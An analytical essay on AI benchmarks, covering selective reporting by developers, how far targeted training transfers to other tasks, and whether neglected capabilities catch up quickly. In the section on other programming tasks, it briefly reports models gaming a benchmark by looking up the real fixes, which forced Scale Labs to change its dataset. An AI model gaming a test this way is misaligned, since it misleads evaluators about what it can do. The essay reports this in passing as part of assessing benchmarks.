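When developers stop reporting a benchmark, it does not necessarily mean they are putting less effort into that domain. Leading developers dropped MATH-500 while they were working intensively on mathematics and their models were improving rapidly on the hardest FrontierMath problems. A much weaker model scores 98.6% on MATH-500, so a high score no longer set their models apart.

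Cost is a less convincing explanation, at least for the largest companies. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of testing the most advanced models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 even at its most efficient reasoning setting, and a single run of nine models on nine benchmarks for an academic leaderboard cost $40,000. These costs could deter a university or a small start-up, but they are trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU is cheap to run, so saturation is a much more likely reason for dropping it.

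Developers can also leave out embarrassing results. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues object that model cards let companies showcase strengths and omit failures. The scores companies do publish can also be more favourable than independent ones. In its paper on the first Gemini models, Google reported 71.8% on MMLU, where outside researchers measured 65.2%.

An omission still doesn't prove that the result was bad. Claude Opus 5 had the best SWE-Bench Pro score (79.2%) among the models that Agarwal and Jain compared, but they found no published results for it on three other programming benchmarks that OpenAI had reported. A reader who saw only those three benchmarks might think Anthropic had neglected programming. Anthropic did admit that Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 on cybersecurity, but Mythos 5 is also an Anthropic model, so the admission doesn't direct customers to a competitor.

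A model may also lead on a test by luck. Each day in the second half of August 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues gave leading models the same set of mostly everyday tasks. The three best, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. As on LM Arena, a developer that publishes only its best results will include some lucky ones.

Selective reporting can distort the record even when none of the results are due to chance. Suppose a developer puts equal effort into programming and law, runs ten tests in each and publishes only those on which its model leads. If the model leads on seven tests in programming and three in law, programming fills 70% of the results table. That share measures the developer's advantage over its rivals, which depends on their effort and the difficulty of each domain as well as on the developer's own work.

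How much a displayed test reveals about effort depends on how likely the developer was to display it anyway. By Bayes' rule,

odds of high effort after seeing the test = odds before × P(display | high effort) / P(display | low effort)

For example, a developer might display a popular coding benchmark 90% of the time if it had worked hard on coding, and 60% of the time if its model had only improved in general. The ratio is 1.5, so an observer who started with even odds should raise the probability of high effort to 60% after seeing the benchmark. If the developer would display another test 40% of the time after high effort but only 5% of the time otherwise, the ratio is 8, and seeing that test instead would raise the probability to 89%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a rare or costly display can be better evidence than a routine one.

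### Stronger evidence of effort

A benchmark that a developer builds itself is evidence of its priorities, because building one takes staff time. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reported results from an internal test in which a model had to fix a fault or add a feature in an open-source project. The new model solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had therefore put work into measuring this kind of task at least eight months before it previewed Claude Code. It also built BioMysteryBench, the biology test it highlighted for Claude Fable 5, which fits Kourabi and Patel's report that Anthropic was expanding its work on biology. However, the developer chooses the questions in such tests, and outsiders may be unable to check the scores.

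Poor results are also informative, since a developer can't be displaying them to flatter its model. When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and said it expected rapid improvement. Thirteen months later it claimed to have the best model in the world for computer use. Anthropic released the feature before most of the gains, so it wasn't just advertising a skill that had appeared by accident. But it may have chosen computer use because early experiments suggested that progress would be easy. The sequence is therefore evidence that Anthropic put effort into computer use, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that effort.

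Other records could confirm when the work began. If a developer advertised for lawyers six months before a legal benchmark first appeared in its announcements, it probably invested in law before it had a result to show. Job postings are public and dated, but a company may leave a position unfilled or assign the new employee to several domains. An acquisition involves more money, but the buyer may want the target's customers or engineers rather than its expertise in a domain.

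Purchases of training tasks are the most direct evidence of a developer's priorities, because developers buy them to train models for a particular kind of work. OpenAI's purchase of copies of hundreds of websites, for example, is hard to explain except as an investment in computer use. These purchases usually become public only through leaks and interviews, so a researcher would seldom have a complete record for even one developer.

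With enough dated records, a researcher could compare the dates of the first hiring or purchase, the first appearance in a launch announcement, and the first large gain on an independent test in each domain. If hiring and purchases repeatedly came first, the launch tables would be a late but usable record of effort. If gains came first and hiring followed, developers would be moving toward domains where their models had already done well, and the tables would mostly record success.

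## Whether targeted gains carry over to other tasks

A developer that trains a model to repair faults in Python projects hopes that the model will also improve at work outside the training tasks. Such improvement is transfer, and it can reach three distances:

- New items of the same kind, such as faults in projects the model has never seen.
- Different tasks in the same domain, such as writing tests or building a whole program.
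- Other domains, such as chemistry or contract law.

The reach of transfer determines how much uneven effort matters. Suppose programming and law are equally easy to improve, and a developer puts 4 units of effort into programming and 1 into law. Each unit brings one point in its own domain and τ points in the other, so

gain in programming = 4 + τ

gain in law = 1 + 4τ

gap = 3 × (1 − τ)

Without transfer (τ = 0), programming gains 4 points and law gains 1. At τ = 0.5 the gains are 4.5 and 3. At τ = 0.9 they are 4.9 and 4.6, so a fourfold difference in effort leaves almost no difference in skill. If transfer were strong, differences in effort would explain less of AI's uneven abilities. If a large gap persisted despite strong transfer, the weaker domain would have to be harder, or the models would have to lack something specific to it, such as good vision.

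A developer could measure τ by training two copies of a model, one with the targeted tasks and one without. Outsiders usually have only successive releases, which differ in size, data and training all at once. They can still compare how much scores on two tests rose between releases. This is more informative than comparing the scores themselves, because one test may have a stricter grader.

### New items of the same kind

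*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early check. It compared models' scores on GSM8k, a set of school word problems whose answers had long been online, with their scores on GSM1k, a set of just over 1,000 new problems that people wrote to match the style and difficulty of the originals. Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. The leading models of the time lost very little. Models that had memorised some GSM8k answers could still solve many of the new problems, so they had also learned arithmetic.

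In programming, the SWE-rebench leaderboard regularly adds tasks based on recent bug fixes, so models are less likely to have seen the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 57.6% of its tasks and the larger Gemini 3 Pro solved 56.5%. Flash also scored higher than Pro in Google's own results on SWE-bench Verified, where the best scores were then around 80%. Models could have scored higher on the older benchmark because they had memorised it, but the recent bugs may also be harder. Settings also affect scores a great deal. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B nearly doubled its score when it reasoned for longer.

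Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reports scores for six newer models on the old and new versions of a benchmark in which maintainers of open-source projects set the criteria for acceptable code.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
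| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |

The six models scored within 8 points of one another on the old tasks but are spread across almost 22 points on the new ones. The new tasks' reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, so every model should do worse on them. If the added difficulty had lowered every model's log-odds by as much as it lowered Opus 5.5's, Grok 4.7 would have scored about 39% and SWE-2 about 41%, but both scored much lower.

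Larger tasks may separate strong models from weak ones better than small tasks do. Alternatively, training on smaller tasks may have raised the old scores of the four models that fell furthest more than it raised the others'. SWE-2, which dropped from third place to last, is Cognition's own model. The drop makes it unlikely that Cognition designed the new version of the benchmark to favor SWE-2, but it doesn't show whether the company had tuned SWE-2 for the old version.

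### From passing tests to acceptable code

A repair can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this gap with four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written repairs from five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each repair. They accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

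On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human programmer usually has.

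METR may also have slightly overestimated the gap, because it assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the tests. Its check of 31 such repairs found an exception in only one of 27 tasks. But OpenAI's later audit found overly narrow tests in about 49 of the 500 tasks, so maintainers might have accepted more of the failed repairs than METR's small check suggests.

Whether the two measures rose together matters more for transfer. The maintainers' rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best at their release. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' rate rose faster. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstate how much AI code is ready to use, but weak evidence that gains on the tests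 failed to carry over.

Models with similar test scores differed in code quality. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse in style and in its fit with the project's standards, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in quality. Anthropic may have worked on quality directly, or quality may have improved along with other skills. Either way, a model does not automatically gain code quality by reaching a certain score on SWE-bench.

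More recent results on security are just as mixed. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, tested whether AI-written code works and whether it is also secure. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share of tasks with working code rose from 67.6% to 82.1%, and the share with secure code rose almost as many points, from 20.1% to 34.1%. But Claude Opus 5 wrote secure code on 32.4% of tasks, nearly matching Astra, even though it wrote working code on only 73.7%. Compagna published the results through Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools and benefits if people think AI-written code is insecure. That interest is more reason to doubt the percentages themselves than the change between the two OpenAI models.

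### Other programming tasks

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* tests different skills on projects drawn from SWE-Bench Pro. In one part, models answer 124 technical questions that require them to run the software and trace what happens across several files. The best models fully answered about 30%. In another, models write missing tests, and the best scored under 45%. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%.

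The standard for a pass can change a model's score as much as switching from repairing code to understanding or testing it, so a gap between scores on these tasks doesn't by itself show that skill in repair hardly helps with the others. In a Snorkel AI benchmark that tracks how code quality declines as a project grows, three leading models solved 69% to 74% of the steps by the most lenient measure but 14% to 16% by the strictest measure of the same work. Faulty tasks also inflate scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs had to change its test-writing dataset after Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began looking up the real fixes.

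MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, is better evidence that coding skill extends beyond small repairs. The model has to rebuild a program without seeing its code and match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests, which average 34% of the total. The 25 programs include data tools, interpreters and cryptographic software.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes an attempt to rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure.

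When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier had scored about 30%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the finding that 17 of the 25 programs were perfectly reconstructed at least once. Epoch AI warns against comparing scores on its current leaderboard with the original ones, because the leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and gives models a larger budget.

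Most coding benchmarks ask for a repair or a single new feature, so this progress suggests that models learned more than one task format. Memorisation could also explain some of it, because the programs are open source and models have probably read the originals during pre-training. But Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had partly memorised, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the result. Developers may also have trained models on similar tasks, since any documented command-line program can be used to check a rebuilt copy exactly. MirrorCode shows that coding skill extends to much longer tasks, but only where the specification is unusually complete.

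### Scientific reasoning and scientific forecasting

The same question arises in science, where developers have long reported scores on difficult exam questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could predict research results published after their training data ended. The researchers turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into four types of question: whether something would be achieved, when, by which method, and how the model would go about it.

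The newest model, GPT-5.4, chose the right method from a list 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the older GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, which is no better than chance or GPT-4o's 51.9%. Always answering no would have scored 57%. When models had to propose their own method, GPT-5.4's answers were much more detailed than GPT-4o's, but their score for matching the method that had worked rose only from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 10.

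These results do not clearly show one skill improving while a related one stood still. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on the yes-or-no questions about advances from before its training data ended, so its poor result can't be due only to the difficulty of predicting the future. The questions themselves may be the problem. One asks whether researchers will show that a particular class of drugs strengthens painkillers in mice without increasing certain side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline, and a human pharmacologist might well have said the same. The models were also tested on somewhat different sets of questions because their training data ended at different times.

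Wu and colleagues found that giving models more information from before the cutoff improved their forecasts but didn't remove the weakness. Their study shows that better scores on one kind of scientific question do not guarantee better scores on another. It is weaker evidence of how well AI would choose a research project, because that choice usually involves broader alternatives than the exact result of one experiment.

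### Training in one domain and testing in others

Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* explains why practice on mathematics and code might help elsewhere. A model that learns to notice its mistakes and try again, or to divide a problem into parts, can use those habits in almost any work. However, they can't supply missing facts or help a model read a screen that it sees poorly.

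Products seldom show how much training on other tasks helped. OpenAI trained its research tool Deep Research on new web-browsing tasks. As Toner points out, the tool may be good because OpenAI trained it heavily on browsing, or because earlier work on mathematics and code meant that a little browsing practice was enough. An observer can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many browsing tasks OpenAI used.

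Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the training data. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Reasoning?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. Most of those that were good at mathematics had not improved as much in other domains. To find out why, they trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, some with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, and others with reinforcement learning.

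Both approaches improved mathematics, but the copy that used reinforcement learning also improved on other tasks, while the copies that imitated solutions often lost general skills. Huan and colleagues summarise the difference in a transferability index:

transferability = average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics

A transferability of 1 means that other tasks improved as much as mathematics did, and a negative value means they got worse. For example, a model that gains 40% in mathematics and 10% elsewhere has a transferability of 0.25.

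The likely reason is that imitation changes the model more than necessary. A worked solution comes from another writer, so the model also learns that writer's wording and habits, even where its own were better. Reinforcement learning strengthens steps the model already takes some of the time, so it changes less of the model's other behaviour. Huan and colleagues found larger changes after imitation than after reinforcement learning, both in the model's internal activity and in its choice of words. Weak transfer among earlier open-weight models may therefore reflect the training method more than any natural boundary between domains.

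*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to 92,000 tasks with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation and tables. Models improved in mathematics, code and science even when they trained on other domains, but they improved substantially in logic, simulation and tables only when they trained on those domains. Models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters that trained on all six domains beat the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7%, respectively, across 17 tests.

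Cheng and colleagues connect this pattern with pre-training, since the three domains that benefited from training on other domains are also the ones that appear most in pre-training data. Training in one domain may bring out skills that a model has already partly learned but build few new ones. If so, years of work on coding would have helped more with science questions than with computer use, because pre-training data contains less good visual material than good text. That would explain why computer use stayed far behind even if transfer was strong between some other domains.

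These experiments may understate or overstate how far gains carry over in the most advanced models. Larger models have usually learned from more data, so fewer domains are unfamiliar to them and practice may carry over further. They can also learn from harder problems, on which a small model would never earn a reward. But leading models have already practised on a great many problems and may have learned the generally useful habits long ago, in which case more mathematics problems would teach them only mathematics. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees noticed something similar with mathematics training. Small experiments are a better guide to which training methods preserve other skills than to how much a leading developer gains from transfer.

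In an editorial for a yearly review of AI safety research, Leech argues that transfer contributed little to AI progress in 2025. Leech says models improved at coding, vision and other things that developers explicitly worked on, but not hugely at anything else, because developers were bringing more kinds of task into training. One example is xAI's Grok 4, which was trained with an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning and had excellent benchmark results, but which Leech considers the most uneven of all the models. Leech presents these as subjective impressions. They don't settle how much transfer occurs, because targeted tasks should improve most even if transfer is considerable. Tasks that developers had no reason to target provide more useful evidence.

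### An obscure puzzle game

*Starburst* is a text-based game created in 2024 to measure human intelligence. The player receives observations of the sky in a small fictional universe and has to work out that universe's laws. The player gets better instruments over 20 stages, called eras, and the task becomes easier, so solving the game in an earlier era is a better result. The game requires little specialist knowledge, carries no prize and has had hardly any publicity, so developers had no evident reason to train for it.

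Their models still improved a great deal. GPT-3.5 solved the game in era 18 and GPT-4 in era 17, while o1 sometimes solved it in era 16. The designer thought that any earlier solution would require real reasoning, because a model could no longer rely on a law described in its training data. In February 2025 he doubted that the next models would get that far, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the following month, and by April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached era 10. Two human players had solved the game in eras 6 and 5.

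Several developers overtook one another in turn. General improvements in reasoning probably carried over to the game, since it would be a strange coincidence if each developer had secretly trained on it. But Anthropic's models improved more slowly and didn't get past era 16 until Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Coding was already a large part of the company's business by then, so programming skill apparently wasn't enough by itself. The designer wondered at the time whether Anthropic was deliberately holding back its public models' general intelligence, but an emphasis on other skills would also explain the delay. The next model, Opus 4.6, was the best in its price range.

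The game has weaknesses as a measurement. The steps between eras are not equal, and the designer considers the step from era 10 to era 9 the hardest, because before era 10 players have no full map and must work from incomplete sightings. Only a few people have played the game to the end, and the designer changed the procedure for testing models from Opus 4.6 onward. The game has also been public since January 2025, and the designer removed details of the solution after a reader warned that a post about it might end up in training data.

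To check for leaked answers and for the effect of the game's length, the designer made two shorter games with different laws. Gemini 3.1 Pro mastered the two-hour game, but no model had mastered the four-hour one. Leaked answers therefore can't explain all of the progress. *Starburst* is evidence that improvements reached an untargeted task, but it doesn't show that they came from training on mathematics or code. Developers may have trained on other scientific puzzles, and their models also gained from better pre-training.

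### What would distinguish broad transfer from separate purchases

If transfer is broad, a developer can work mainly on coding and mathematics and still expect gains in law or office work. If it is narrow, the developer has to pay for each skill. These two possibilities predict different results:

| Comparison | If transfer is broad | If developers pay for each skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model, one with extra coding practice | The extra practice also improves law and office work | It improves coding and little else |
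| Famous and obscure tests of similar work | Scores rise at similar rates | Famous tests improve much faster |
| A domain before and after a developer buys tasks for it | It was already improving steadily | It improves sharply after the purchase |
| Developers with different purchases | Their models have similar strengths | Their strengths match what they bought |
| The number of tasks each new domain requires | It falls as models improve | It stays about the same |

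Comparing two copies is the most decisive test, because the results of the others could have alternative explanations. Scores on obscure tests could rise along with scores on famous ones because models got larger, and models from developers that made different purchases could have similar strengths because they were pre-trained on the same data. Correlations among benchmark scores have the same weakness. A sharp improvement after a purchase is stronger evidence for separate skills, if the developer didn't time the purchase to coincide with a better model.

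Current evidence suggests that targeted gains carry over only partly. Models can usually handle new problems of a familiar kind, and some improvements extend to unfamiliar puzzles, but higher scores on related tasks have not reliably brought better code quality or scientific forecasting. Toner expects general skills from domains where answers can be checked to let a model learn a new domain from hundreds or thousands of chosen examples. At the task prices Barber and Denain reported, 1,000 examples would cost between $200,000 and $2 million.

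The total would then depend on how broad each new skill is. One set of 1,000 tasks might teach a model to be a personal assistant, or only to book flights, with another set needed for scheduling meetings and another for preparing a daily briefing. If an assistant's work consisted of 50 such narrow skills, the tasks alone would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little sign of improvement when models played the same complex board game repeatedly, which suggests that models can't yet avoid these costs by learning on the job.

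## What happens when developers turn to a neglected capability

If a domain lags only because developers have neglected it, the gap should shrink quickly once they start working on it. Confirming this would require progress in the domain to speed up only after that work begins, and to be faster than in domains where effort stayed the same. Rising scores alone wouldn't be enough, because models improve in most domains anyway.

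If developers worked hard on a capability for years and it improved little, that would count against neglect as the explanation for its weakness. So would a gap that closed before anyone worked on the domain, because a lack of targeted effort can't have been what held it back. Setting a deadline for improvement in advance also helps, because otherwise a believer in neglect can always explain failure by saying that developers should have tried harder.

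### Catching up with a rival

The broadest evidence comes from LM Arena. Raman and colleagues followed its ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They looked at each occasion on which a developer's top-rated model changed. For every category, they measured how far the old model trailed the best rival and how much the new model then gained. Twelve developers had enough releases to include, which gave 106 changes of model and 848 observations. They fitted the equation

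improvement = developer's usual gain in the category + general gain in the category that quarter + β × gap + error

and estimated β at 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12. A 10-point larger gap therefore went with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and higher in 2026 (0.85) than in 2025 (0.46). It hardly changed when the researchers measured the gap to the second-best rival instead of the best. In practical terms the differences are small, since a 10-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning about 51.4% of comparisons.

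Some catch-up could be an illusion known as regression to the mean. Suppose a model has a true rating of 1400 in both mathematics and coding, and its best rival has 1420 in both. Through luck in the voting, the model scores 1390 in mathematics and 1410 in coding, so it appears to trail by 30 points in mathematics and 10 in coding. The developer then releases a model of the same strength, and this time both measurements are accurate. Mathematics, which had the larger apparent gap, seems to have gained 10 points, while coding seems to have lost 10.

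If real improvement were unrelated to the gap, errors alone would produce a slope of

v_old / (V + v_old + v_rival)

where V is the variance of the true gaps, and v_old and v_rival are the variances of the errors in the two ratings. With a standard deviation of 20 points for the true gaps and 5 for each error, the false slope is 25/450, or about 0.06.

Raman and colleagues corrected for this effect using the Arena's published error margins, which lowered their estimate only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also randomly split 116,257 comparisons from 2025 into halves and calculated separate ratings for the same models from each half. Any catch-up between the halves had to be false. Its slope averaged 0.10 over 20 splits, compared with the 0.14 implied by their correction. Luck in the voting therefore explains only a small part of the result.

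The correction doesn't remove real ups and downs between models. A training run may turn out badly for mathematics, and the next model may return to the developer's usual standard without any extra work on mathematics. The regression would also count this as catch-up, because it measures performance relative to each developer's usual level in a category.

Raman and colleagues also separated the effect of the developer's own rating from that of the rival's. A model that was 10 points weaker in a category went on to gain about 6.4 points more, while a stronger rival made no detectable difference. Developers may have been repairing their own weaknesses whatever their competitors did, or their weak results may partly have corrected themselves. Either explanation fits these results better than a race between rivals.

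The regression can't show what would happen in a domain that every developer neglects. If all models are equally weak there, the measured gap is zero, even if they could all improve a lot. Where a gap exists, at least one developer has already shown that current methods work, and others may be able to buy the same training tasks. The data also don't include spending, so they can't show that the developers that caught up had shifted any effort to do so.

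### Chess

Chess is an example of a neglected skill that mainly needed data. OpenAI disclosed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games written out move by move, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison (2024) thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by November 2024. *Debunking the Chessboard* quotes an OpenAI employee who put the playing strength at around 1800, the level of a good club player.

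These facts don't amount to a before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI didn't say when it added the games or how well the same model would have played without them. Players at the time also found that GPT-4 was worse at chess than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a generally weaker OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting. Training on the games was evidently not enough if later training or the format of the conversation hid the skill. In an experiment Willison describes, a model played much better when the prompt included three examples or asked it to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one.

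Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, came closer to the missing experiment by training a language model with only 50 million parameters on chess games. Within a day it played at a rating of 1300, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Another copy reached 1500 after a few more days, which he estimated was within 300 points of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A player rated 300 points lower than an opponent can expect to score about 15% against them.

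The small model started with no knowledge of chess or anything else, so its progress came entirely from the games. This is strong evidence that language models which couldn't play had lacked suitable data, at least for reaching the level of an ordinary club player. It doesn't show how hard it would be to reach master level the same way.

Google's models later did well too. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings on Game Arena, including chess, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. If Willison was right about the state of chess in November 2024, Google caught up in little more than a year. Google DeepMind runs the platform with Kaggle, so it had a reason to pay attention to these games. But a model can rank first without playing well, and Gemini's general reasoning had also improved.

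### Computer use and office work

Developers put more effort into computer use after Anthropic released an error-prone first version in October 2024, for example by buying copies of websites to train on. OpenAI now claims that GPT-6 Astra leads its rivals in both computer and browser use. Even if it does, computer use may still lag behind programming.

To catch up, computer use has to improve faster than programming. METR found in 2025 that time horizons in the two domains were growing at similar rates, so the gap wasn't closing. If extra effort halved the doubling time for computer use to 98 days while the doubling time for programming stayed at 196, computer use would gain one doubling on programming every 196 days. Closing a gap of 40 to 100 times would then take 2.9 to 3.6 years. For most of that time, computer use could still seem to lag persistently, even if the effort to improve it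 was very successful.

The scoring rule also affects how sudden progress looks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task in 36% of attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 98%, it completes the task in 67% of attempts, while a score that gives partial credit for each step rises by only 3 points. Anyone claiming rapid catch-up on a benchmark such as OSWorld therefore has to use the same kind of score at both dates.

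Office work became a priority later. In January 2026, suppliers of training environments expected it to be their fastest-growing market. That October, Epoch AI tested whether AI could automate its jobs by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It concluded "not yet". One test can't show how fast the models were improving, and replacing staff is a much higher standard than helping with a spreadsheet.

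In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, failures on written work tasks took more than two years to halve. If neglect was the main obstacle, failures should fall clearly faster than that among models trained after developers began buying office tasks in large numbers. If the rate stays the same after several years of such purchases, neglect is a much less convincing explanation.

### Two games that models suddenly learned

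Models had shown little sign of learning when they played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI built a benchmark, EBR-bench, around the game because it is obscure and requires little vision. A model plays the opening segment repeatedly and takes notes, and only its last playthroughs count. It can achieve up to 21 objectives. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

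Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that AI models' scores stayed flat over up to 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level. Their main mistake was taking on too much fatigue, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. They took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, so their days lasted about 8 rounds instead of 15.

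The models also explored very little. A player builds a deck of cards before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Yet Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than some older models had. Advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide that Epoch AI wrote later helped more.

The expert in that report was a single player who had achieved 20 objectives. To get a better human baseline, Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game from the benchmark makers' personal and professional networks. It paid them $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, to learn the game under conditions close to the models'. Two dropped out. The highest human score so far is 21.

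The July finding was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that leading models have performed above the human median on average since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, and have occasionally matched the best human players. Astra initially made a very large gain with the help of one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's strategy. The best human participant had also used the card, but Epoch AI banned it to test learning more broadly.

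Models also began to benefit from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. In July the difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October it was 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting and between 2 and 3 for other leading models.

Part of the earlier weakness may have come from the test itself. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, concluded that the test's setup didn't bring out the models' full ability to learn. One setting limits how much text a model can accumulate before it has to summarise it. Lowering that limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, about as much as most leading models later gained from practice.

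There is no evidence that developers trained for Earthborne Rangers. In July, Epoch AI thought developers probably hadn't prioritised such games, and Astra came out only two months later. Astra also improved greatly on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, where it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A general improvement in learning new games would explain both results, although developers may have trained their models on other long games.

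Progress at Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, was similarly fast. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models went from barely beating the game to winning more than 90% of attempts at the easiest setting. This improvement took six months, according to Epoch AI. At the hardest setting, the models still won at most 20% of attempts.

A better harness can produce some of this progress without new training. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that leading models won no games in five different setups. Researchers then built an agent that carried forward an organised set of notes instead of its whole history. It won 3 games out of 10 without stored memories and 6 out of 10 with a library of tactical rules. Human players win 16% of games at that difficulty. With only ten games per setup, the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck,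 but both results are well above zero.

### Difficult or merely untried

A low score in a domain where nobody has tried hard is weak evidence that the domain is difficult for AI. One research project did try hard with the game Slay the Spire 2. AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* describes AlphaDefect, a system trained by reinforcement learning for this game alone. It wins about 80% of games at a level long known as the hardest. The project used roughly one training chip for each of the game's six characters, along with one or two machines to run the game. That is very little hardware by the standards of a leading AI developer.

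Small outside projects like this one and Karvonen's can therefore show that a domain was merely neglected. If a small project succeeds, a large developer probably could too. A failure is harder to interpret, because a large developer has better models and far more computing power and might still succeed.

Success may also depend on an amount of practice that other domains can't provide. AlphaDefect drew on 14.2 billion decisions, which would take a person about 450 years at one per second. Researchers can generate that many decisions in a card game by running hundreds of copies at once, but they can't do this for court cases. A general model that has to learn a new job from ten attempts can't rely on that much practice either.

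The same distinction applies to EBR-bench. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar board games and quickly raise its score, which would show that the model had been weak at such games because developers had neglected them. But the model might still be no better at learning an unfamiliar task from its own mistakes. To find out whether that ability had improved, Epoch AI would have to test the model on a game unlike those in its training.

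### Failed attempts

Successful attempts to improve a neglected capability are easier to find than failed ones. Developers announce new skills but may quietly abandon projects that didn't work, and people often recognise that a domain was neglected only after somebody has improved it. Suppose developers make 20 attempts to improve weak domains and half succeed. If they publicise every success but only one failure in ten, outsiders will see 10 successes and 1 failure, so the success rate will look like 91% instead of 50%.

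The medical training by Mahmoud and colleagues is a rare published example, though a small one, of an attempt to improve a neglected capability that went wrong. It raised the rubric scores it targeted, but stronger models judging without the rubrics mostly rated the original model's advice as better. The rubrics were part of the problem, and better ones might lead to a different result, so the experiment doesn't prove that medical advice is intrinsically difficult.

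Driverless cars progressed slowly despite heavy effort. Google began its project in 2009 and took 11 years to offer driverless rides to the general public. Someone who believed in 2009 that neglect was the main obstacle, and that five years of work would overcome it, would have had to conclude by 2014 that something else, such as the need for extreme reliability, was holding driverless cars back.

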